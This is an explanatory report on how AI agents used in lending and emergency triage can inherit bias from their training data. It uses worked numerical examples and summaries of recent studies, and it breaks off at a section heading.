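# Testing AI agents in finance and healthcare for bias inherited from their training data

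## What AI agents decide in finance and healthcare, and what counts as bias

An AI agent is software that takes a series of steps towards a goal, such as looking up records, running other programs, writing documents and sometimes issuing a decision. Most agents run on a language model, the technology behind chatbots. As of December 2026, banks use agents to prepare loan applications for approval, a cancer centre is putting one on its nurses' telephone line, and private companies use AI to review treatment requests for Medicare, the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. These systems learned from records of people's past decisions and writing, and some of those people treated some groups worse than others. Testing for inherited bias means checking, ideally before release, whether an agent repeats that treatment.

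### Models and agents

A model is a mathematical procedure that turns inputs into an output, using internal numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit a set of examples. Lenders have used one kind, the predictive model, for decades. A bank starts with its files on past loans, which record what it knew about each borrower at the time (income, debts, years in the job) and whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the internal numbers until the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. The bank can then enter a new applicant's details and get an estimate, such as a 4% chance of default. To turn estimates into decisions, someone still has to choose the cut-off above which the bank refuses a loan. A hospital can train a model in the same way, using patients' vital signs and later admissions to intensive care.

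Lending can be largely automated without an AI agent. The US lending company Upstart reports that more than 90% of the loans on its platform go through without human intervention on its side. Its model uses over 2,500 variables, according to StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) Exceeds Q2 CY2026 Expectations, Stock Jumps 11.3%* (2026). TD's *Our Strategy* lists a machine-learning platform for deciding car loans among the Canadian bank's tools for faster service.

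A language model, by contrast, learns from text that the bank or hospital did not choose. Its developer trains it to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and then trains it further to follow instructions. The resulting model will attempt tasks for which it had no specific training. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models one fixed written instruction and 39,375 past cases from a Greek emergency department, and had each model rate how urgent every patient was. They did no extra training, so anything the models had absorbed about age, illness or pain came from their developers' data.

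An agent combines a model with a scaffold, which is the instructions, tools, memory and sequence of steps that engineers build around the model so that it can act. TD's first agent, announced on May 21 (TD, 2026), handles applications for mortgages and home-equity credit. It sorts the applicant's documents, extracts the key facts, calculates income, checks the figures against some of the bank's policies, confirms consents, searches for discrepancies and writes a summary memo. By the bank's early figures, this takes under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours. TechTarget's *Ethical considerations of agentic AI and how to navigate them* notes that the outcome of such a process depends on prompts, plans, tool choices and the state of outside systems as well as on the model.

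One of those tools may be a predictive model. A loan agent could gather the documents, get an estimate of default risk from the bank's scoring model and write a recommendation. The scoring model was trained on the bank's old files and the agent's language model on web text, so a tester who examines only one of them can miss bias inherited by the other.

On April 17, 2026, three US federal bank regulators narrowed their definition of "model" and left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The new definition covers methods that turn input data "into quantitative estimates". Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's commentary, argues that checks designed for estimates don't work for agents, because agents produce actions. That distinction is slightly too simple, since TD's agent produces a memo, but the practical point holds.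 A lender can compare default estimates with later repayments, but it has no equally simple way to check whether an agent asked one applicant for an extra document and let another proceed without one.

### What the systems do today, and how far they act alone

Most AI agents now used in lending prepare decisions that people then make. TD's agent stops at the memo, and an underwriter, the employee who approves or refuses the loan, takes over. First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents for compliance reviews of applicants for government-backed small-business loans. These reviews used to take eight to ten hours and now take less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). In October, Customers Bank of Pennsylvania had only pilot results, in which closing a commercial loan took seven days instead of the bank's usual 30 to 60, according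 to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks also use AI tools to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules to match.

On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, following an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) sets out the two main standard terms for how much a human does. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before it takes effect, while with a "human on the loop", a person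 monitors the system and has the practical ability to intervene. The framework also suggests that banks may classify a use of AI by its consequences and by how much agency they hand over, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. This classification is also a sensible way to decide which uses to test most thoroughly for bias.

Healthcare has fewer systems in full use than finance, but many more studies. The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, so software will often be a caller's first contact with that process. Software is also becoming the first contact for treatment advice.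 Patients of several US health systems who use a home cancer-care service first reach an agent called Remi, which answers some of their questions itself (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

In emergency departments, the software has mostly advised nurses. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation of one tool in actual use, which found that nurses using it were more accurate at spotting patients who needed critical care and that patients moved through the department faster. Britain's National Health Service plans to roll out AI triage nationally by April 2028, but *NHS AI Triage Deployment Will Affect Millions* (Pkhakadze, 2026) notes that the plan's safeguards for equity remain unclear.

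Researchers have so far studied the accuracy of these tools much more than their fairness. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage. They pooled four studies of adults and found that the AI gave a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't about 87% of the time. They found only projections based on assumptions about equity, with no observed outcomes, and they want equity audits before hospitals adopt such tools routinely.

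The dispute over who really decides has gone furthest in insurance. Since January 1, 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required Medicare patients in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests, and the agency that runs Medicare invited them to use AI. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, explains that a human clinician must review every denial and that the companies earn a percentage of the savings. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, nevertheless concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to those companies. A digital-rights group sued for the programme's records, and its article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials and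 include reports of patient harm. Hanson cautions that one batch of those records, the agency's warning letters to contractors, doesn't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

Having a human make the final decision therefore protects against bias less than it seems to. An underwriter who reads a three-minute memo sees the facts the agent selected, in the order and tone it chose. If the memo describes one applicant's second job as "additional income" and another's as "irregular earnings", the underwriter is deciding from biased information. Tests have to cover the information an agent gives to people as well as the decisions it makes alone.

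### Two cases

Two imaginary agents serve as examples from here on. The loan agent resembles TD's, with one step added. It reads a mortgage applicant's pay slips, bank statements and credit record, calculates their income and debts, checks these against the lender's policy, and writes a memo. It then recommends approval, refusal or referral to a senior underwriter. If it recommends approval, it also proposes an interest rate.

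The emergency agent reads the note that staff write when a patient arrives, along with the patient's age, symptoms, vital signs and any earlier records it can find. It then assigns a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a widely used scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) that reflects how ill the patient seems and how many tests and treatments the visit will probably need. A nurse can change the level. If the agent assigns a patient with chest pain a 3 instead of a 2, that patient will probably wait longer for a doctor.

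### What counts as bias

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids or limits different treatment. A system has inherited bias when the data or models behind it lead it to treat groups differently in ways that the merits of the cases don't justify. The hardest part of applying this definition is deciding whether the merits justify a difference, as the example of the loan agent shows.

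Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply. The agent approves 70% of A and 50% of B. That looks bad, but now split the applicants by debt:

| | Low debt | High debt | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 640 of 800 (80%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 700 (70%) |
| Group B | 320 of 400 (80%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 500 (50%) |

Within each band, the agent approves both groups at the same rate, so the whole 20-point gap comes from group B carrying more debt. The table doesn't show whether the gap is unjustified. That depends on whether debt predicts default equally well in both groups, and whether the lender could use another measure that predicts as well and refuses fewer people in group B. For some critics, it also depends on why group B has more debt, which people can disagree about even when they agree on all the numbers.

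The law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It would be disparate treatment if the agent approved 80% of low-debt applicants in group A but only 70% of otherwise identical applicants in group B because of their group membership. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The debt rule could be an example, since it doesn't use group membership but still harms group B more.

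Deleting race from the file doesn't rule out either problem, because permitted information can act as a proxy, meaning that it partly reveals a protected attribute. Postcode is the classic example in the United States, where lenders refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods for decades and many cities remain segregated. With 2,500 variables, many could be proxies, and combinations of them can reveal more than any single one. A language model can also use first names, schools and turns of phrase as proxies. A second meaning of "proxy" matters in medicine, where it can be a measurable substitute for what a model should predict, such as past spending on a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is. If a hospital spent less on one group than on equally ill patients in other groups, the substitute makes that group look healthier than it is.

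Bias also differs from plain error, which was common in the Greek triage study. Nedos and colleagues scored the models' agreement with the hospital's physicians on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.467 and the worst 0.176. One model caught fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians had marked for admission, while another leaned heavily towards admitting people. (These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.) Nedos and colleagues call such a lean "bias" in the ordinary statistical sense of a tendency to err in one direction, which doesn't show whether a model treats groups differently. The hospital didn't record ethnicity, so these data can't show whether the mistakes fell evenly across ethnic groups.

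An emergency triage agent might rate 10% of patients as less urgent than they are. If it does this to 10% of every group, it is inaccurate and perhaps unfit for use, but it isn't biased in the sense that matters here. If it does this to 6% of one group and 14% of another group of the same size, it is biased, but its average error rate is still 10%. An accuracy test would give the same result in both cases, so detecting the bias requires counting errors by group.

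### Compared with what

People are also biased. Cheng notes that emergency triage often rests on subjective criteria that lead to bias, and Nedos and colleagues cite research in which Black and Hispanic patients often received less urgent scores than White patients. Human lenders practised redlining, the refusal to lend in Black neighbourhoods. So evidence that an agent is biased doesn't by itself show that a bank or hospital would do better without it, though an agent that is less biased than the staff may still be unfair.

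A test should therefore state what it is comparing. It can compare the agent with itself by changing only the patient's apparent race and checking whether the urgency level changes. This isolates the effect of race and needs no human benchmark. A test can also compare the agent with the people who do the job now, on the same cases. Where the agent only advises, the test should compare nurses who use it with nurses who don't, since a nurse may correct a biased suggestion or rely on it.

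Treating human decisions as the correct answers is riskier. The Greek study did this with the ratings of 25 trained physicians, which was reasonable for its purpose. But if physicians under-rated one group's pain, an agent that matched their ratings perfectly would repeat the error for every patient in that group and still get a perfect score. Using later outcomes, such as who needed intensive care or who repaid a loan, avoids some of this problem, but outcome data are incomplete because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

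A biased agent can affect more applicants than one prejudiced loan officer, because a lender can use it at every branch. The agent is easier to test in one respect, since it will assess the same application a thousand times with only the name changed, while a loan officer would notice the repetition.

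## Tracing how bias passes from training data into a model

The loan agent's scoring model and its language model pick up bias from different sources. The scoring model's faults depend on which facts the bank recorded in its loan files, and about whom. The language model learned from web text, then from people's ratings of its answers, and perhaps from text that another model wrote. An agent can also take in bias while it works, from the records it retrieves and the tools it calls, but this section covers only training. The source of a bias affects how to repair it. For example, correcting a bad column in the bank's loan files does not remove a stereotype from the language model.

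### Past decisions used as labels

A label is the recorded answer that training teaches a model to reproduce. The natural label for a loan model is whether the borrower repaid. But a lender may use its own past decisions instead, since it has one for every applicant and doesn't have to wait years to see how a loan turns out. The model then learns to predict what the lender's loan officers would have decided. If they refused creditworthy applicants from one group, a model that copies them perfectly will do the same.

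The emergency agent would have this problem if its developer trained it on the urgency levels nurses assigned, without checking what later happened to the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues give examples from other fields in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Hiring algorithms predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, which reflect racial and gender biases. Policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which partly depends on whom the police watch.

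A model can inherit bias from its training data because it learns to reproduce patterns in that data. It is usually less clear how biased a particular set of past decisions was. The files alone may not be enough to tell, because a loan officer may have known something about the applicant that isn't in the file.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The obvious way to remove the bias is to delete group membership from the data before training. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 equally creditworthy people from group B applied for loans in the past, and the lender approved 70% of A and 50% of B. Within each group, postcode made no difference to the decision. But 80% of group A live in postcode 1 and 20% in postcode 2, and the proportions are reversed for group B.

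| | Group A | Group B | Past approvals | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode 1 | 560 of 800 approved | 100 of 200 approved | 660 of 1,000 | 0.66 |
| Postcode 2 | 140 of 200 approved | 400 of 800 approved | 540 of 1,000 | 0.54 |

The lender trains a model on these decisions with postcode as the only input. The best the model can do is score each applicant by the past approval rate in their postcode, which is 0.66 in postcode 1 and 0.54 in postcode 2. With a cut-off of 0.60, the lender now approves everyone in postcode 1 and no one in postcode 2, which means it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 60, although the model never had anyone's group as an input.

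Most of the widening comes from the cut-off. The average score is 0.636 in group A and 0.564 in group B, a difference of only about 0.07. But the cut-off turns a small difference in score between postcodes into approval for every applicant from some postcodes and none from others. At a cut-off of 0.50 the lender would approve everybody, and at 0.70 nobody. Real models have more inputs and give less abrupt results.

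If the lender had known whether every applicant would repay and had used that as the label, both postcodes would have received the same score, provided creditworthiness didn't vary by postcode.

### A poor stand-in for the target

The best-known example of using medical spending as a proxy for illness is a commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues investigated. It helped US health systems choose patients for programmes that provided dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

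The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The training label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. This seemed reasonable, since sicker people generally cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money.

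The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and anaemia at the same score, so they had to be sicker than White patients to get the same offer of help.

The algorithm's cost predictions, though, showed little racial bias. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so scores based on cost understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White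 patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, all in the same way and all without race, and changed only the label. These were the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
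|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The new group accounted for less of the spending, but that is probably acceptable in a programme for people with complex illnesses.

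The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Human review had done much less, even though the doctors had extra information about their patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

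The evidence for this route is the strongest because the researchers held the patients and the method constant and varied the suspected cause. They are less sure why spending was lower. They cite other research on poor patients' difficulty in reaching care, on distrust of the health system and on physicians' perceptions of Black patients, but their own data don't distinguish between these explanations. The better label is also imperfect because a chronic condition is recorded only after a diagnosis, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

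Lenders face a similar problem. Obermeyer and colleagues note that credit scores predict outcomes related to income, and so incorporate disparities in employment and pay. Repayment matches what a lender wants to predict more closely than medical spending matches illness, so the same fix may not be available. Even with an accurate label, a lender can face the harder question of whether it should act on it.

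### People missing from the data

A model can also misjudge a group because its training data includes too few of the group's members. Suppose 20% of borrowers with short credit histories default in group A, but only 5% do in group B, where a short history is a weak indicator of default, perhaps because many members have recently moved to the country. The lender's data includes 900 borrowers with short histories from group A and 100 from group B. Of these 1,000 borrowers, 185 defaulted, so a model that uses only the length of credit history gives each of them an 18.5% risk. That is close to the actual rate for group A but almost four times the rate for group B.

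Collecting more records is of limited help. With 500 borrowers from each group, the estimate falls to 12.5%, which is now wrong for both groups. The model needs information that distinguishes the cases, such as a credit record from abroad.

Repayment is a better label than past approval, but a lender has it only for people who got a loan. Suppose its officers used to require savings from group B but not from group A. The repayment records then include no one from group B without savings, so the model has to judge such applicants using records of people who differ from them. The error can go in either direction. Because group B's borrowers had to meet a stricter standard, they may have repaid unusually well, and a model with a good proxy for group might even favour later applicants from group B. But if the lender fills in the missing records by counting everyone it refused as a likely defaulter,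 those labels reproduce the officers' old decisions.

This kind of mistake can last indefinitely, because as long as the new model refuses the same people, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. One direct way to find out is to lend to a random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, though the lender loses money when some of them default.

These examples are calculations from assumptions. A tester would need a particular lender's records to measure the effect there.

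### Associations in web text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word in unlabeled text, so it can learn anything that makes one word more likely to follow another. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", a model that predicts text well has to reflect that. The model therefore tends to assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an otherwise similar one.

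*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked how bias toward stereotypes developed, using more than 780 model copies saved at different points in training. Each test item paired a stereotyped sentence with its opposite, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so a score of 50% means no overall preference.

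In one model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the score rose most sharply within roughly the first 7% of pretraining, at about the time the model was learning basic language skills. After that, the score stayed fairly level.

To connect the bias to the text, the team measured how often words occurred together in samples of the models' own training data. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)), where p(x, y) is how often two words appear together and p(x) and p(y) are how often each appears. If one word is in 10% of passages and another is in 1%, they would appear together in 0.1% by chance. If they appear together in 0.3%, the ratio is 3 and the measure is positive. The model also tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference for pairs that had a stronger stereotyped association in the text. This correlation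 was absent before training began and appeared within the first 2,000 steps.

This is good evidence for the route, though it is still a correlation. The team controlled for word frequency and sentence length, but some other property of the text could contribute. They also compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, which is closer to an experiment. The results were inconsistent, so leaving out a suspect source is not a reliable way to reduce bias. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of test sentences, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two sets. When the proportions of two large collections were varied, scores on one test stayed between 61.0% and 63.5%, with no steady trend.

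Chance also affects which biases a model learns. Ten models that differed only in their random starting settings had similar overall scores, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. A developer who finds a particular bias in one model therefore can't assume that the training text made it inevitable.

The cleanest test would be to edit the training text, retrain the model and see whether the bias changes. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to do this that includes swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mention particular professions.

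Outsiders usually have to guess how a commercial model acquired a bias. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to develop obesity when the children differed in only one characteristic. When one child was urban and the other rural, the Western models tended to pick the rural child and the Chinese models the urban one, although all the questions were in English. Different training text is a natural explanation, but the developers may also have used different raters and fine-tuning, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

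Some researchers look inside the model for the link between training data and bias. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that both direct and indirect cues to race or ethnicity activate internal features associated with stereotypes, though unevenly. Its tests include clinical notes. Removing the word "Black" from a patient's record may therefore leave other cues with a similar effect, as postcodes do in a loan file.

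### Fine-tuning and human ratings

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of material. They often ask people to compare pairs of answers and then adjust the model towards the preferred ones. The model therefore learns from the raters' judgment, including any prejudice they don't notice in themselves. Fine-tuning usually makes the model more polite and more careful in what it says about social groups, but whether the model is also less biased depends on how one tests it.

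*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied eight models from 2023 and 2024, all trained partly on human ratings. One of them, GPT-4, did very well on direct tests. When a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time.

The researchers then adapted a method from psychology. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about weddings and offices, and asked it to put one of the names beside each word. They calculated the score by adding the share of Julia's words that fitted the stereotype to the share of Ben's that did, then subtracting 1. A complete stereotype scores 1, and an even split scores 0. If five of Julia's seven words are about weddings and five of Ben's seven are about offices, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.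 In one run with "white" and "black" as the choices, GPT-4 put all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Across the eight models, the researchers found 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested for.

They also tested the models' decisions. For example, a model would write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for the executive post. The biases in decisions were weaker than in the word test, but they again appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

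It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a loan agent. GPT-4 showed less bias when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. The loan agent also judges applications one at a time, so that weaker result is closer to its work. A hospital system that chooses which of two patients gets the next bed is closer to the comparison tasks. GPT-4's associations were linked to its decisions, with each one-point rise in its association score multiplying the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second.

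*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) supports the general warning. It compares models' internal estimates of a user's expertise with their visible answers, and concludes that behavioural tests underestimate the models' internal associations. It also found that stating the user's occupation reduced the differences linked to irrelevant traits. A full loan file might have a similar effect by leaving the model less to infer from stereotypes, though this is an untested guess.

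Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning itself contributes to bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that it can make hidden bias worse. In ambiguous contexts, the fine-tuned models they studied failed to represent race in their early internal processing, while models without this training did. Sun and colleagues think this probably keeps the models' safeguards from switching on. Yahia and colleagues found much smaller changes. They compared three models before and after fine-tuning, disrupted the words that named a group, and then restored the models' internal states one place at a time to see which brought the stereotyped preference back. The same places mattered before and after fine-tuning, and states copied from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored the preference about as well as the fine-tuned model's own states.

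The two teams measured different things, so both may be right. A model's preference between sentences can stay almost unchanged while its behaviour on a word-association task gets worse. Neither result shows a rater's own prejudice passing into a model. Bai and colleagues hypothesise that asking people to compare answers may amplify existing biases. To test this, someone would have to train copies of one model on ratings from different people and compare the results.

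### Whether removing stereotypes makes decisions fairer

If stereotypes in a language model cause unfair decisions, weakening them should make the decisions fairer. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues tested this on three small open models in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2026). They used questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Before any change, the Llama model gave the stereotyped answer an average probability of 78%.

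The training lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer and raised that of the alternative. It also penalised the squared difference between the two probabilities and any change in the model's responses to neutral prompts. Llama's stereotyped answer fell to 53%. Without the penalty on the difference, ordinary unlearning pushed another model, Gemma, all the way to the opposite stereotype.

The researchers then used the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from standard datasets, and compared the results for men and women. When they fine-tuned the language models to make the predictions directly, 23 of 27 fairness comparisons improved. The improvements were statistically significant for gaps in favourable predictions and in error rates. The evidence was weaker for gaps in accuracy (p = 0.089), although the researchers call all three improvements significant in one passage.

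Unlearning had mixed results on German Credit, a small credit dataset. It narrowed the gap in favourable predictions from 10.7 to 7.8 points for Gemma and from 13.8 to 7.0 for a third model, Phi, but widened it from 5.0 to 11.8 for Llama. None of the three was a good credit model to begin with. They were right 67% to 68% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple statistical model.

In the income task, all three models predicted high earnings for men more often than for women, by 31 to 34 points, and unlearning reduced these gaps by about one point at most. Fine-tuning had taught the models to reproduce recorded incomes, so most of the gap probably came from the records. Some of it may reflect real differences in earnings, since the task was to predict what people actually earned.

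The researchers changed the stereotypes and then measured later decisions, which gives better evidence of cause than a correlation would. The study covers only gender, and only models with up to eight billion parameters. Arzaghi and colleagues say they haven't established that less stereotyping always means fairer decisions. For the loan agent, it makes sense to treat a debiased language model as a new model and test its decisions again.

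### Synthetic data and outputs taken from another model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The student can pick up the teacher's biases along with its knowledge, and may exaggerate them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that bias compounds with each round of such training, but doesn't test this.

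*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested a related case, in which a model learns from its own text. The researchers trained a small model on 27,752 real biographies covering 28 professions. It then wrote new biographies, either by completing the openings of real ones or by following three real examples. The researchers trained on the new text and repeated the process five times. In one version they kept training the same model, and in the other they started afresh each time and passed on only the text. After each round they measured the gap between how well the model recognised men's and women's professions in real biographies. A higher score means a larger gap.

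| How the model got its new text | Gap at the start | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, completing openings | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, following examples | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Fresh start, completing openings | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Fresh start, following examples | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in all four versions, and most of the increase remained in three of them. In the fourth, the gap grew for two rounds and then shrank almost to its original size. By then the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, so the gap may have narrowed only because the model had become worse at everything.

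Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that bias grew before the usual warning signs appeared. The first round supports this. When the same model completed openings, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the knowledge score barely changed. Later rounds are less clear, since that score eventually fell to 32%. The experiment shows that the loop can amplify bias, but it covered only gender, one very small model and one kind of text, so it doesn't show how much amplification occurs in commercial models. Developers who mix in plenty of human writing may see less amplification. Earlier research that the team cites found that this limits the general decline in quality, but that finding doesn't establish that it limits bias.

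Banks and hospitals could also introduce bias themselves by generating training data with a language model. A lender with few records from one group might ask a model to invent more, using some real ones as examples. The lender could check the result by skewing the examples by a known amount and measuring how far the invented records shift, a method described in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025). *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that fine-tuning on even harmless-looking text can give a model social biases, so reading the records isn't enough.

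## Following bias through an agent's steps

Bias can also enter after training, while an agent works on a case. Suppose the loan agent receives an application from someone who earns $4,000 a month at a hospital and $1,000 driving a taxi at weekends. Debt payments, including the new mortgage, would be $2,000 a month, and the lender's limit is 45% of income. The applicant passes if the agent counts both jobs, because the payments come to 40% of income, but fails if it ignores the taxi work, which raises the figure to 50%. Several of the agent's steps can affect the result.

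### One application, step by step

The agent starts by searching the bank's files for the applicant's records and the rules on second jobs. Search tools often rank documents by how closely their text resembles the query, so a name or another personal detail in the query can affect what the agent reads. For example, the agent might find the ordinary rule on second jobs for one applicant and a warning about undeclared cash for another. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that changing an irrelevant demographic detail altered the retrieved content in 28.52% of tests. Race had the largest effect, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age.

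The order of the retrieved documents also affects the bias in an agent's answer. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that they could approximate the bias in a model's answer by multiplying each document's bias by a weight for its position and adding the results. In tests of political and gender bias with four open models, the formula predicted the bias of new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings. A tester should therefore save the documents the agent retrieved, in order, as well as its answer.

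Some agents also keep a memory of earlier work. An underwriter might have told the loan agent months ago that taxi drivers from a certain country always inflate their earnings, and the agent may retrieve that remark when it reads this application. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* with 100 rounds of ordinary requests, some of which they rewrote to include a biased aside. Every 20 rounds, the agent scored people from 0 to 100 who differed only in group membership, and the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. With 30% of requests rewritten, this spread grew over 80 rounds by 5.65 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 with one memory system, but by 1.72 with another. The spread barely changed for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

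Ma and colleagues then had a second model label suspect memories before the agent used them. With a capable model as the labeller, the 5.65-point increase fell to 2.55, but with a much smaller model it rose to 6.25. Plain facts about a user can also change how a model performs. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that stored user profiles significantly changed the results of 11 of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding, though that task is very different from lending.

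Next, the agent may ask for more evidence, such as a letter from the taxi firm. If it asks 20% of group A and 40% of group B, and a quarter of those asked in each group give up, then 5% of group A and 10% of group B drop out before the agent decides, and a test that covers only decisions will miss them. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) counts these requests by group, but its test agents never receive a reply, so it can't yet measure bias in what a tool returns.

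That bias could come from the scoring model or from a simpler tool, such as an identity check, which may fail more often for names that have several spellings in English. The agent then has to interpret the failure, and might treat it as a technical problem for one applicant and a sign of fraud for another.

If one agent reads the documents and another makes the recommendation, the second may depend on the first agent's summary. If that summary describes a taxi driver's income as "irregular earnings", the second agent can't discover without the bank statements that the money arrived every week for three years.

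To meet the lender's limit, this applicant needs an income of at least $4,444. Crediting half of the taxi earnings gives $4,500, which is enough, while crediting 40% gives $4,400, which isn't. The same $100 difference wouldn't change the result for someone who earns $8,000 with the same debts, so a test that includes only applicants well within the limit can miss a bias that changes the result for those close to it.

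The agent also writes to the bank's records. IBM's *Introduce data bias risk for AI* warns that an agent that modifies a database can bias later actions by itself or by others. Suppose groups A and B have equally steady earnings, but each time people apply, the agent adds an "irregular earnings" note to the files of 10% of group A and 20% of group B. If nobody removes the notes, 27% of group A and 49% of group B have at least one after three applications. The gap has grown from 10 points to 22, even though the agent adds notes at the same rates each time.

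Interest rates can create another loop. If the agent proposes higher rates for group B, the larger payments may push more of its members into default. A scoring model trained on those loans will then rate similar applicants as riskier.

### Stigmatising language in medical notes

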